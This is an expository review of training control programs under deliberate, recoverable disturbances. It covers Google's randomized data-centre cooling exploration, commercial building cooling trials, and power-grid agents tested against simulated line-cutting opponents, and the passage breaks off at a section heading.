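# Training Learning Systems on Deliberate, Recoverable Disturbances in Safety-Critical Domains

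## Why a learning system might be disturbed on purpose

Exposure training means deliberately disturbing a system while it learns, so that it experiences recoverable failures before it faces irreversible ones. Engineers have cut lines in simulated power grids, shoved walking robots and made small random changes to the cooling of a working data centre to give control programs experience they would not get in normal operation. Finding out whether this experience improves a program's performance requires an experiment that compares it with a program that never had the experience.

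### Too few emergencies to learn from

A program that learns from a system's ordinary operation learns mostly about ordinary operation. Power grids, for example, are stable nearly all the time, so the operating points in their records (snapshots of generation, demand and voltage across the network) are mostly stable ones. Giraud, Charles and colleagues (2025), in *A Dataset Generation Toolbox for Dynamic Security Assessment*, note that a program trained on such records has gaps at the rare critical states, which are the ones an operator most needs it to recognise. To fill these gaps, they computed operating points close to the boundary between secure and insecure operation for two standard test networks. A secure grid is inside its operating limits and settles again after a small disturbance. A decision tree trained on these borderline points also classified points far from the boundary accurately.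 Labelling states is easier than acting on them, but the result suggests that examples close to failure are more useful for training than their rarity in the records would imply.

Hospitals have the same shortage, and they also can't let a program experiment on patients outside a formal trial. This is a problem for reinforcement learning, the usual way to train a control program. The program learns by trial and error, guided by a numerical score, so it has to try bad actions to find out that they are bad. Medical researchers therefore train on the records of past patients. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 studies of this kind. Three had evaluated their models in a prospective trial on people, two had used a simulator, and the other 45 relied on historical data alone.

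Historical data can also make a model look better than it is. In an experiment on virtual patients with diabetes, Frost and colleagues averaged the training records into fixed blocks of time, as 43 of the 50 studies had done in some form. A standard estimate based on those averaged records predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the models achieved when they treated the virtual patients.

The records contain too few emergencies, and nobody is allowed to create real ones at will. Small or simulated deliberate disturbances are an attempt to get around both problems.

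### A thermostat as the running example

A learning thermostat illustrates the basic terms. Every few minutes, it reads the room temperature, the weather and the time of day, then chooses an action, such as how warm to make the water in the underfloor pipes. The rule that turns readings into actions is its *policy*. After each action, it receives a *reward*, a number that is high when the rooms are comfortable and the energy bill is low. Learning means changing the policy to increase the total reward over time.

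*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller built for a real house and gives the usual formula for the sum of rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. Each r is the reward at one step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The learning procedure looks for the policy with the highest expected sum, meaning the highest average, and this causes much of the trouble with emergencies. An event that occurs in one training run out of ten thousand barely changes the average unless its penalty is enormous, so training does little to favor a policy that handles the event well.

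A *perturbation* is a deliberate, bounded change to the system's inputs, actions, parts or surroundings. Someone might add an error to the thermostat's temperature reading, delay its commands, weaken the heat pump by a fifth, or leave a window open in January. A failure is *recoverable* if people can return the system, and everyone it affects, to an acceptable state. For example, they can recover from a living room dropping to 15°C for an evening. If a frozen pipe bursts and floods an occupied house, the failure is probably not recoverable, though the same burst in a simulator requires only a restart. *Nominal performance* is how well the thermostat works without perturbations, as it does in most houses nearly every day of the year.

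### Testing under stress and training under stress

Disturbances can come from a simulator, a small live trial or natural variation. In a simulator, engineers can break anything as often as they like, but a policy that copes in a simulated house may not cope in a real one, because the two differ. This difference in performance is called the simulation-to-reality gap. A small live trial has the real physics, but every disturbance must be mild, such as a half-degree change to the thermostat in a house whose owner has agreed to it. Learning from natural variation, such as cold snaps and sensor failures, adds no new risk, but nobody chooses when these events happen, and there is seldom an identical house to compare with.

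Engineers use stress from any of these places in two ways. They can test a finished system by freezing the policy, disturbing it and recording what happens, or they can train with the disturbance by letting the results change the policy. Manjavacas and colleagues were testing when they examined how well their heating agent adapted to varying building conditions. *When Stress Becomes Signal* (2026) also describes a form of testing, in a very different field. It presents a method for finding where stress on a group of cooperating language-model agents produces useful variation, but the method "does not yet convert that variation into improved behavior", which the paper leaves to future work.

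A good stress test can keep a bad thermostat out of a house. But a pass is not evidence that exposure to stress during training helps, because the controller may never have had any. Finding out whether it helps requires training systems under stress. The distinction between testing and training blurs when engineers find a fault in a test, add it to the training data and retrain the controller. The test has then become part of the training, and the retrained controller needs a new test on something else.

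### The proposal of Jin and Lee

The general argument for training under stress in dangerous settings comes from Ming Jin, a researcher at Virginia Tech. It builds on the term *antifragile*, coined by the essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb, and on related terms.

Suppose a front door stands open for an hour in winter. A fragile thermostat overreacts, locks the heat pump at its limit and leaves the house cold all night. With a robust one the temperature hardly moves. With a resilient one the temperature drops and then returns to where it was. An antifragile thermostat handles the *next* open door, or the next broken window, better than it would have done had the first door stayed shut. One shock is therefore not enough to tell resilience from antifragility: someone has to look at what happens on a later occasion, and has to know what would have happened without the earlier one. (Formal definitions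 exist, and they disagree with each other.)

Jin (2024), in *Preparing for Black Swans*, proposes that designers of machine-learning systems aim for this last property, including in hospitals and power grids. He suggests seeking out variation within safety constraints, rather than tinkering at random, so that any failures are recoverable. In critical domains, he would do this through simulation and small-scale tests. He adds that natural disturbances may already offer plenty to learn from, perhaps more than engineered ones, which would reduce the need to risk creating any. He would keep conventional robustness as a safety net.

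A year later, Jin and Lee (2025) took this argument further in *Position*, a paper addressed to the field at one of its main conferences. They object to testing a system's safety only once, before release, because its surroundings change afterward, test designers don't think of everything, and a system that meets no new challenges may lose some of its ability to handle them. They want controlled exposure to rare events to become standard practice during deployment as well as in training. For high-stakes fields, they recommend realistic simulators or isolated test networks. Where live testing is unavoidable, they would start with a small group of users or a non-critical use and watch closely for near misses.

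Jin acknowledges several obstacles. Regulations may forbid deliberate stress. The parts of a critical system are connected, so a disturbance in one can spread to others, and in some settings the controlled experiments that the idea depends on may be impossible. The stress must also be strong enough to teach the system something without being dangerous, and nobody has a general method for finding that level.

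The larger weakness is in the evidence. Both papers lean on analogies such as vaccination, muscles that grow with exercise and forests that benefit from prescribed fire. Each of these gains from stress through a known mechanism. The immune system, for example, keeps a memory of the pathogen. A thermostat has no such mechanism unless its designers build one, and even then, what it learns from an open door has to carry over to a broken window. Neither paper trains a system and measures whether this happens. Jin and Lee cite related work, such as programs that adapt faster after training on a wide range of tasks, but concede that most of these examples show only part of what they mean by antifragility. Their proposal is best read as a testable hypothesis.

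### The comparison that would settle the matter

An experiment could compare two thermostats with the same network, learning algorithm and amount of training. One trains in a normal simulated house and the other in a simulated house that someone keeps disturbing. The experimenter then freezes both policies and compares them on disturbances that neither met in training, and again on days with no disturbance. The experimenter repeats all of this from several random starting points, because the results of training depend partly on chance.

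Without equal training, the exposed system may do better because of extra practice. In *RobustRLlib*, a large benchmark of methods meant to make policies withstand disturbance, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave most online methods the same training budget as the standard algorithm those methods build on. One group, which trains against a program that corrupts the sensor readings, kept its official budget of about 5 million steps, while its standard counterpart had 2 million. Chen and colleagues defend the choice on the grounds that the method's inventors reported their own results under that pairing. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but it leaves open how much of any advantage comes from the corrupted readings rather than the extra training.

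The final test has to use *held-out* disturbances, meaning ones absent from training in kind or in size, because otherwise a system may pass by memorising. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents trained against attacks of one fixed size withstood attacks of that size, but the protection did not transfer well to much weaker or much stronger ones. Testing them only at the training size would have made them look far more robust than they were.

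The comparison should include nominal performance because exposure to disturbances can ruin it, and a system that handles extreme conditions well but ordinary ones badly is a poor choice. Lee and Lee (2026) write in *Taming the Adversary* that unconstrained disturbances destabilise training and often cause performance under normal conditions to collapse.

*Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (Boitel and Zhang, 2026) reports a thermostat experiment fairly close to this design. One heating controller was trained on a single simulated room. Another was trained on simulated rooms whose 25 physical properties, including the building envelope and the heat pump's characteristics, changed with every training episode. Both were scored in euros, with discomfort and overworked equipment counted as costs. Compared with the single-room controller, the varied-room controller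 cost 8.7% more in the original room and 51.4% less in a room with different physics. If the single-room controller's costs are about the same in both rooms, the varied-room controller costs less overall once more than roughly one room in seven resembles the unfamiliar one.

That is a real gain with a modest downside, but everything happened in simulation. The test used only one unfamiliar room, and nothing shows that it lay outside the range of rooms the exposed controller had trained on. The room was new to the other controller but may have been quite ordinary to the exposed one. Boitel and Zhang give a training length only for the exposed controller.

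Other results are more mixed. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) compares two agents with the same network and optimiser settings, both controlling simulated walking robots. One trained with a random fault, such as a weakened motor, a delayed command or a heavier body, in four out of five episodes. It did better on average across the conditions it had trained on, but it could do worse than the agent trained without faults when certain faults occurred after training. The paper's explanation is that a policy that has to tolerate everything may respond less sharply to the specific fault that occurs.

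The broadest comparison in Chen and colleagues' benchmark used 220 different perturbations. Methods designed for robustness beat standard ones on average at every level of severity, but their lead shrank from 10.3 points on a normalised scale at the mildest level (for instance, gravity 10% off its usual value) to 5.1 at the harshest (40% off). This is useful evidence about robust methods as a class but weaker evidence about exposure to disturbances, because several of the methods never disturb the learner's surroundings and only change how it learns from a fixed set of data.

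The same benchmark shows why safety should be measured separately from task success. Under unfamiliar conditions, two exposed controllers for a robot arm each opened a drawer in about 99.6% of attempts. The one trained with a safety cost kept the strain on the arm's joints within budget in 84% of attempts, while the other never did.

Even in a perfect version of the experiment, the final test must be survivable. In a live hospital or on a live grid, it can therefore use only disturbances that people can reverse, so any conclusion about how the system would handle the disaster people worry about remains an inference. The experiment is still the right standard for the seven cases that follow, from data-centre cooling to software agents. For each case, it matters what the engineers disturbed, whether they had an otherwise identical system that had not been disturbed to compare with, and whether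 the later test contained anything new.

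## Small random changes to the cooling of a working data centre

*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment on a live server floor at Google. The researchers let the floor's fans and water valves drift at random for three hours, within limits, and built a new controller from the readings. They also built two controllers of the same design from data without random changes, so the experiment comes fairly close to comparing systems trained with and without deliberate disturbances.

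Chilled water flows to many dozens of air-handling units on the data centre floor. Each unit blows hot air from the servers across coils of cold water, then returns the cooled air to the aisles where the servers draw it in. The controls on each unit set its fan speed and how far its water valve opens. Running every unit at full power would keep the servers safe but would be expensive. The engineers wanted to keep the temperature and air pressure in the aisles just below their upper limits, since overheated servers can slow down or be damaged.

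Each unit already had a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, a standard type of feedback controller that adjusts a fan or valve according to how far a nearby reading is from its target. Because these controllers acted independently, some units could do little while others ran at full capacity to compensate, so another layer of software had to rebalance them. Setting up the cooling of a new floor this way typically took weeks.

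### A random walk with limits

During the three hours, every fan and every valve followed its own random walk, with a new step every 30 seconds:

u[t+1] = max(u_min, min(u_max, u[t] + v)), where v is a random number between −Δ and +Δ.

Here u[t] is the current setting, Δ is the largest change allowed in one step, and u_min and u_max are the ends of the safe range. All values of v between −Δ and +Δ are equally likely.

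Suppose a fan has a safe range of 40% to 70% of full speed, Δ is 5 percentage points, and the fan is running at 66%. If the first random number is +3, the fan goes to 69%. If the next is +4, the sum is 73%, which is above the range, so the formula sets the fan to 70%. A −2 then lowers it to 68%, and a −5 lowers it to 63%.

Small steps can still add up to a large change. With Δ at 5 points, a typical step is about 3 points, and the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps. Without the limits, the fan would typically be about 14 points from its starting point after 25 steps, or about 12 minutes. Each fan and valve can take 360 steps in three hours.

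The range protects the servers, and the cap on each step protects the equipment, because large, sudden changes may wear it out. Lazic and colleagues based the range on the settings in the floor's past records. Where no records exist, they suggest starting with a narrow range and widening it gradually. *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization* (Lu, Zinkevich and colleagues, 2017) develops this idea mathematically. The worst likely outcome was that an aisle would become a little too warm, then cool again once the fans sped up.

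These limits apply to the settings, but the danger comes from the temperatures. In the NIPS reviews of *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018), a referee asked whether the team had also monitored temperatures at critical points during exploration. The published paper plots temperature readings from the exploration period but describes no rule for stopping the walk if temperatures rose too far.

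### Why ordinary records contain so little information

The floor had plenty of past data, and using it would have disturbed nothing, but the old controllers had kept the air leaving each unit a fixed number of degrees warmer than the water entering it. A program trained on these records can predict the air temperature very well by adding that number to the water temperature, without learning what the fan or valve does. If the readings hardly change, it may learn only to predict no change.

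Controls that always move together cause a similar problem. Suppose one extra point of fan speed cools an aisle by 0.03°C and one extra point of valve opening cools it by 0.01°C. If the old controller always raises both by the same amount, the records contain only the combined effect, 0.04°C. A model with the two effects swapped would fit the records perfectly, but it would predict that opening the valve by ten points cools the aisle by 0.3°C, when the real effect is 0.1°C.

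Control engineers call the missing property *persistence of excitation*. Inputs have it if they vary in enough different ways that each one's effect can be estimated from the data. In Lu and colleagues' formal version, the covariance matrix of the inputs must be positive definite, which means that no weighted combination of the inputs stays constant throughout the data. The records in the example above don't meet this condition, because fan speed minus valve opening is constant, but records with independent random changes to the inputs do.

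Lu and colleagues also give a formula that helps explain how a large dataset can be worse than a small one. For a linear system with random noise, their bound on the error in the estimated effects is proportional to 1/√(nλ), where n is the number of samples and λ measures how much the data vary in the direction in which they vary least. A week contains 56 times as many samples as three hours, so the bound would be about 7.5 times smaller if λ were the same. But if λ were a hundred times smaller in the weekly records, the bound would be about a third larger than for the three hours of random changes.

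### From a linear model to a cooling plan

Lazic and colleagues used the exploration data to fit a linear model that predicts the state of the floor half a minute ahead:

x[t] = A₁x[t−1] + … + A₅x[t−5] + B₁u[t−1] + … + B₅u[t−5] + C·d[t−1].

The list x contains the temperatures and pressures, u contains the fan and valve settings, and d contains the temperature of the incoming water and the power the servers draw, which the controller can't change. Learning means estimating the matrices A, B and C. The initial model contains no information about the floor and predicts that nothing will change.

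Three hours of data would be too little to estimate every possible connection among dozens of units, so the team assumed that each reading depends only on nearby equipment. For example, the model predicts the temperature in a cold aisle from readings and fan speeds in up to three neighbouring aisles. Parts of the floor with the same layout share model coefficients, so data from one place improve the predictions for another.

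The controller then uses *model-predictive control*. Every 30 seconds, it searches for a sequence of future settings, about 1,200 numbers in all, with the lowest predicted penalty. The penalty is the sum of the squared distances of each temperature and pressure from its target and of each fan and valve from its minimum setting. The plan must stay within the same safe range and step cap as the random walk. The controller carries out only the first step of the plan, then takes new readings and plans again, which keeps errors in the model from accumulating.

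The program keeps learning during normal operation, but it updates the model only when a prediction is wrong by more than twice its usual error. Without this threshold, data from hours of steady running would outweigh the more informative data from exploration.

### Three hours of exploration against a week of records

The two comparison models had the same structure. One learned from a week of records from the old controllers. The other learned from three hours in which the program always chose the settings within the safe range that its current model predicted would work best. Those three hours covered a wider range of settings than the week of records but included no deliberate experiments, so the program could keep relying on a wrong estimate and never try the settings that would correct it.

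Each model ran the floor for about a day. Lazic and colleagues compared the cost of fan power and water only at times and places where temperature and pressure were close to target, so that a controller couldn't look cheap by letting the aisles warm up. They also separated the results by water temperature and server load:

| Incoming water | Server load (share of maximum) | Three hours of random changes | A week of ordinary records | Three hours without exploratory actions |
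|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20.5°C | Up to 70% | 84.3 | 94.4 | 99.6 |
| Above 20.5°C | Up to 70% | 85.8 | 93.8 | 112.7 |
| Up to 20.5°C | Above 70% | 142.4 | 149.4 | 178.2 |
| Above 20.5°C | Above 70% | 144.6 | 148.9 | 182.1 |
| All conditions | All loads | **110.2** | **117.9** | **140.4** |

The controller with random exploration was cheapest in every row. On average it cost 6.5% less than the one with 56 times as much data, and 22% less than the one with the same amount of data but no exploratory actions. The second comparison is more informative about exposure training because both controllers had the same training time, model and planning method.

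The water happened to be warmer while the controller without exploratory actions was running, and one referee noted that this might have made the comparison unfair. The warmer water explains little of the gap. If that controller had run under the four conditions in the same proportions as the one with random exploration, its average would have fallen only from 140.4 to about 137.

The advantage over the weekly records is less certain. Across all readings, not only those on target, average costs were almost equal, at 115.9 and 116.6. The controller built from ordinary records met both targets in 77% of the data, compared with 86% for the one with random exploration, so part of its disadvantage came from missing targets more often rather than from higher costs. Each controller also ran for only one day, on one floor, with weather and server load uncontrolled, so these results can't show how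 much of the 6.5% difference would recur if the test were repeated.

The team also compared a day of operation under the exploration-trained controller with a week under the existing PID controllers, which had the same kind of temperature target. When the water was cool and the load light, the old controllers had the lower cost, at 95.3 against 106.4. When the water was warm and the load heavy, the new controller had the lower cost, at 128.7 against 187.8. The overall average cost was 116.7 for the new controller and 142.2 for the old ones.

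Those figures come from the squared terms in the planning formula and overstate the money saved. The new controller cost 6% less to run than the old ones, and about 9% less when it controlled the temperature of the cold aisles directly. Lazic and colleagues call this 9% a potential saving and say that a precise figure needs longer tests. The 9% also does not measure the value of random exploration, because the new controller coordinated all the units and ran the floor at slightly higher temperatures and pressures, and either change might have saved money without any exploration.

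The random changes revealed cause and effect only within the normal operating range. Nobody switched off a chiller or broke a fan, so the tests do not show that the controller would handle such an emergency better. Lazic and colleagues note that rare conditions may require further exploration, but they did not try it.

### Exploring in two occupied buildings

A later project made exploration a permanent part of the controller. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes live trials by Google, its AI laboratory DeepMind and Trane Technologies, which supplies building-management systems. One trial was at a university plant that cooled several campus buildings, and the other was in a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Every five minutes, the program chose settings for chillers, pumps and cooling towers.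 Its reward was the negative of the energy used.

The program plans with ten neural networks rather than a linear model. Each network predicts how much energy would be used after an action, and the highest or lowest value that each of 24 restricted readings would reach over the next 15 minutes. The networks start from different random weights and receive the data in different orders, so their predictions tend to differ for situations that are rare in the data. The program uses the spread of the predictions as a measure of uncertainty.

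At each decision, the program generates up to about 100,000 combinations of settings that obey fixed limits on the equipment. It then discards any combination for which the networks' average prediction plus their spread exceeds a limit on the readings. Suppose the water must stay at or below 45°F and the average prediction for a combination is 44.6°F. The program keeps the combination if the spread is 0.2°F, which gives a total of 44.8°F, but discards it if the spread is 0.6°F, which gives 45.2°F.

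In 95% of decisions, the program then picks the action with the lowest predicted energy use *plus* the spread, which penalises uncertain predictions. In the other 5%, about 14 decisions in a full day, it ranks actions by predicted energy use *minus* the spread and chooses at random, with better-ranked actions more likely. If one action is predicted to use 500 kW with a spread of 10 and another 505 kW with a spread of 40, the usual rule picks the first (510 against 545), but the exploration rule ranks the second higher (465 against 490) because it might use much less energy. Google's earlier random walk did not favour promising settings in this way.

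Because the filter relies on predictions, Luo and colleagues could guarantee the limits on settings but not the limits on readings, and accepted a small number of violations. The program kept to most of the limits on readings about as often as the existing rule-based controller. If it broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount, or found no permissible action, the building automatically returned to the old controller, and a person had to switch the program back on.

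The team alternated the two controllers daily for three months at each site. They excluded the first two hours after every changeover, so that one controller's effects would not count toward the other's results, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling demand. This is a much better design than giving each controller a single day. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the program used 9% less energy at the campus and 13% less in the mixed-use complex. The old controller was a fairly strong baseline, since engineers had tuned it before the trial.

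The trials did not include a version of the program without exploration, so they don't establish that the 5% of exploratory decisions produced the savings. Better evidence for exploration comes from a problem during development. Networks trained on the old controller's records often predicted energy use from the weather, the load and other readings, without using the proposed action. Their predictions on those records were still accurate because the old controller rarely varied its actions.

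Choosing the input data more carefully fixed part of the problem, but the networks still did not learn how the number of condenser-water pumps, which use a lot of power, affects total energy use. To fix this, the team discarded the old records and trained only on data from the days when the program was in control, even though this left about a tenth as much data. They hypothesize that the old controller followed such fixed patterns that the effect of the pumps could not be separated from everything else. This explanation matches what happened on Google's server floor.

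### Learning from the records alone

The main evidence on the other side comes from a live deployment in a commercial data centre in China. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller entirely on existing records, 20 months from one server room and 15 from another. They had no simulator and made no exploratory changes to collect data. The controller ran for more than 2,000 hours during 2024. Cooling energy per unit of server energy was 14% to 21% lower than under the existing PID controllers, and the team saw no violations of the temperature limits.

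Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that records from conventional controllers cover a narrow range of situations. To compensate, they build into the model which sensors are near which cooling units, and they train it so that its predictions forward in time agree with its predictions backward in time. They also penalise the controller for actions that differ greatly from those in the records. On a small test system with 22 servers and one cooling unit, removing the requirement that forward and backward predictions agree made the controller noticeably less efficient.

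The 21% saving comes from comparing a day in November with days in May. The team chose periods with similar server loads, and a before-and-after test in November also showed a clear drop in cooling energy, but this evidence is less convincing than alternating days over three months. The team's controller also beat Google's 2018 method on the test system, but that system had only one cooling unit, so Google's method could not benefit from coordinating many units. The test also did not isolate the effect of exploration.

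*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a hotel cooling controller that learns every night from recorded data. It has run on 104 units only in "shadow" mode, in which the system logs the controller's commands without carrying them out. An earlier version learned in a simulator built from the hotel's records. For some units, the simulator reproduced the correlation between open valves and hot rooms instead of the cooling effect of opening a valve. For many others, the simulated valve had no effect.

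*Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (Jadhav and Liu, 2026) uses a year of records from the Frontier supercomputer in the United States to estimate that small changes could have recovered up to 96% of about 85 MWh of wasted cooling energy. Nobody tried these changes on the machine. The calculation also assumes that the returning coolant stays at the same temperature when the flow is reduced or the supply is warmed, although either change would normally affect that temperature.

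Physical knowledge improves what a program can learn from records. In *Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations* (2025), a model with built-in physics had prediction errors within 5%, compared with 7% to 9% for a purely data-driven one. But the test used two ordinary days of operation, and Luo and colleagues found that a model can predict ordinary days well and still be wrong about what happens when someone changes a setting.

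### When deliberate disturbance is still needed

The success in China shows that a good cooling controller does not require random exploration. Google's comparison used one week of records and a simple linear model. Over 15 or 20 months, seasons and server loads change a lot, and this natural variation may reveal much of what a random walk would. Nobody has yet trained a method as strong as that of Zhan and colleagues both with and without a few hours of deliberate changes. A referee in 2018 asked whether past records could help Google's model too, but none of the three models in the paper combined such records with exploration data.

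The case for disturbance is strongest on a new server floor, where there are no records and a few hours of small changes can replace months of waiting. It is also strong when the old controller never varied a setting, or always varied two together, because more records of the same kind will not show what each setting does. Engineers can check for this beforehand by looking at how much each setting varies independently in the records.

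Changes in the equipment are another reason to keep varying the settings. At one of Luo and colleagues' sites, a sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the one used for the safety limit. The program learned to set the chiller to 47°F to get water at the permitted 45°F. If a technician corrected the chiller's sensor, the same setting would produce water that was too warm. A program that keeps trying slightly different settings is more likely to discover such a change quickly, though ordinary monitoring might catch this one just as well.

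A controller that learned only from records still has to behave differently from the old one to save any energy, so its first days in charge are a live experiment. The operator of the data centre in China treated them as one, letting the new controller run only four of the cooling units in each room at first, then six, and then all of them. After replaying 60 days of records, Ali and colleagues concluded that their controller was fit to take over, but that only an active trial could show whether it was better than the existing system.

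## Power-grid controllers trained against simulated line failures

Grid operators follow the N-1 rule, which requires a grid with N elements to keep working after the loss of any one of them, such as a line or a power plant. When a line fails, its power immediately shifts to other lines. If that overloads one of them, protective equipment may disconnect it too, which pushes more power onto the rest, and a single fault can grow into a blackout.

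Operators check that the grid can withstand the loss of any one element by simulating each loss over the next few hours. *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (Omnes, Marot and Donnot, 2020) explains why this is getting harder. Grids run closer to their limits than they used to, and operators are moving from three-hour to 15-minute intervals, which leaves too little computing time to study every possible loss. The three researchers, who worked at the French grid operator RTE, proposed training a control program in advance, in a simulator where an opponent keeps cutting lines. The program would learn to keep the grid ready for a loss without simulating each one as it runs.

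The grid experiments took place entirely in simulation, because nobody can black out a region to train a controller the way Google could let a server aisle warm up.

### A contest in running a grid

Most of the evidence comes from Learning to Run a Power Network, a contest series that ran every year from 2019 to 2023. Entrants submit an agent, a program that operates a simulated grid in five-minute steps. At each step the agent receives the grid's power flows, production, consumption, and current layout. It can then switch lines on or off, change how lines connect inside a substation, or change the output of power plants.

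Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) note in *Learning to Run Power Networks* that changing the grid's connections is cheaper than changing the output of power plants, because it reroutes power through lines with spare capacity. They also report that nearly all the agents do nothing until a line comes close to its limit, and trace this approach back to the 2019 contest.

Two contests were held in 2020, named after their host conferences, WCCI and NeurIPS. Only the NeurIPS contest had an opponent, and Omnes, Marot and Donnot say this was the only major difference. In both contests, a blackout ended the run. An agent scored −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for doing no better than an agent that never acts, and 80 for reaching the end of the scenario, with up to 20 more points for low operating costs.

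### One cut a day

The NeurIPS opponent followed a fixed random rule. Once in each 24-hour period, at a uniformly random time, it disconnected one of ten lines for four hours. The agent could not reconnect the line during that time.

The opponent chose which line to cut at random, with each line's probability proportional to ρ/α, where ρ is the line's current load as a share of its capacity and α is its average load. Cutting a heavily loaded line is more dangerous because more power has to flow through other lines. Dividing by the average stops the opponent from cutting the same busy line nearly every day. Suppose there are three lines. Line A is at 90% of capacity and averages 60%, so its ratio is 1.5. Line B is at its average of 50%, so its ratio is 1. Line C is at 30% and averages 60%, so its ratio is 0.5. The opponent cuts A with a probability of 1.5/3, or 50%, B with 33% and C with 17%.

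Omnes and colleagues limited how the opponent could cut lines, because one that could cut a line at every step would make the problem unrealistic and probably unsolvable. They chose the ten lines it could attack from those that scheduled maintenance also takes out of service, so agents would already have some experience of losing them. They also randomized the timing and spread the cuts fairly evenly so that entrants couldn't predict the attacks. There was no real equipment to protect, so the limits served to keep the task learnable.

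A trained opponent would have been more dangerous, but the team did not try one, since it would have needed a range of reliable agents to train against.

### Scores with and without the opponent

Omnes and colleagues took four of the top entries and two simple baseline agents and ran them all under both sets of rules:

| Agent | Contest it came from | Score without opponent | Score with opponent | Points lost |
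|---|---|---|---|---|
| rl_agnet | NeurIPS (opponent) | 71.2 | 61.1 | 10.2 |
| binbinchen | NeurIPS (opponent) | 64.0 | 52.4 | 11.6 |
| lujixiang | NeurIPS (opponent) | 73.7 | 45.0 | 28.7 |
| zenghsh3 | WCCI (no opponent) | 58.2 | 19.1 | 39.1 |
| reco_powerline | None (simple baseline) | 25.8 | 10.8 | 15.0 |
| do_nothing | None (never acts) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three exposed agents lost between 10 and 29 points against the opponent, while zenghsh3, the unexposed agent, lost 39, about two thirds of its score.

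Omnes and colleagues take this as a sign that exposure helped, but warn that they cannot fully conclude so because they had only one strong agent from the contest without an opponent. Different teams also built the agents, and the exposed ones scored higher even without attacks. Exposure may have improved their ordinary performance, or they may simply have been better programs. The test was also easy for them because it used the same opponent and the same ten lines as their own contest.

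### Readiness for the next failure

An agent can survive a cut in two ways. It can arrange the grid beforehand so that the cut does little harm, or it can repair the damage afterward. The contest score mixes the two, while the N-1 rule concerns readiness, so Omnes and colleagues devised a separate measure. At each step they simulated the loss of each of the ten lines in turn, before the agent could respond, and gave the line a score S of 1 if nothing overloaded and 0 otherwise. They then sorted the scores from worst to best and added them up with falling weights:

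R = w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + … + w₁₀S₁₀, where wⱼ = exp(−λ(j − 1)/9).

They set λ so that the worst fifth of the lines carries 95% of the weight. With ten lines, λ is about 13.5 and each weight is about 0.22 times the one before: 1, 0.22, 0.05, 0.01 and so on, adding up to 1.29. If the grid could lose any one of the ten lines safely, R is 1.29. If one line is dangerous to lose, its zero takes the largest weight and R falls to 0.29. With two dangerous lines, R falls to 0.06. A plain average would give 90% and 80% of the maximum score in those two cases, which is far too high for a grid that one fault could overload. A measure that counted only the worst line would give zero whether the grid had one dangerous line or five.

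The team averaged R over 24 simulated weeks with the opponent switched off. Only rl_agnet was clearly better than the rest. For each of the ten lines, a cut was less likely to cause an overload under rl_agnet than under the reco_powerline baseline. The other two exposed agents did about as well as the baseline, though their contest scores against the opponent were more than four times the baseline's. The unexposed zenghsh3 was slightly worse than all the others in almost every scenario.

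Omnes and colleagues believe that the two disappointing agents survive mainly by repairing damage, which this measure cannot detect. If so, training against the same opponent led one team's agent to prepare for line failures and the other two to react to them, so an operator who wants N-1 security can't assume that such training will produce it.

### An opponent that learns where to cut

The trained opponent came a year later. Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, state the goal as a max-min problem:

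max over θ of [ min over θ′ of J(θ, θ′) ].

Here θ is the agent's policy, θ′ is the opponent's, and J is the agent's expected total reward against that opponent. The inner optimization finds the opponent that lowers this reward most for a given policy, and the outer one finds the policy with the highest worst-case reward.

A made-up example with three policies and two lines shows how this differs from training on random cuts:

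| Policy | Reward if line 1 fails | Reward if line 2 fails | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 10 | 45 | 10 |
| B | 40 | 35 | 37.5 | 35 |
| C | 5 | 50 | 27.5 | 5 |

Training on evenly random cuts favours policy A, which has the best average but does badly when line 2 is cut. The max-min solution is policy B, which scores at least 35 whichever line the opponent cuts. The max-min formula is attractive because a policy that copes with the worst opponent the rules allow also copes with every other one.

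Pan and colleagues trained their opponent by reinforcement learning, using the negative of the agent's reward as the opponent's reward. The opponent could attack once every 50 steps, or about every four hours, nearly six times as often as the contest's opponent. It could choose from about a sixth of the lines. The team excluded lines whose loss caused an immediate blackout, so the results don't cover cuts that no agent could survive.

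The attacks were tested on agents that had won the 2020 contests. The larger test grids had 36 substations and 59 lines, which allow about 10²¹ layouts, and a full run lasted 864 steps, or three days. The KAIST-agent, which won the WCCI contest, averaged 738 steps without attacks and 35 with them. The PARL-agent, which won the NeurIPS contest, lasted all 864 steps without attacks but only 7 steps (35 minutes) with them. In most runs, a single line cut caused a blackout.

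The PARL-agent's failure is more instructive because it had won the contest that included an opponent. It failed after an average of 155 steps even when lines were cut at random, weighted by load, much as in the contest but more often. Success against one cut a day evidently did not prepare it for one every four hours, let alone for well-aimed cuts.

Pan and colleagues also checked whether their opponent was only exploiting quirks of one agent. They trained it against a copy of the KAIST-agent, then used it to attack the NANYANG-agent, which placed third in the WCCI contest. The NANYANG-agent's average survival fell from 451 steps to 98. The opponent seems to target lines that are critical to the grid itself, so keeping an agent's code secret would not be enough to protect it.

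### Training against a fixed opponent

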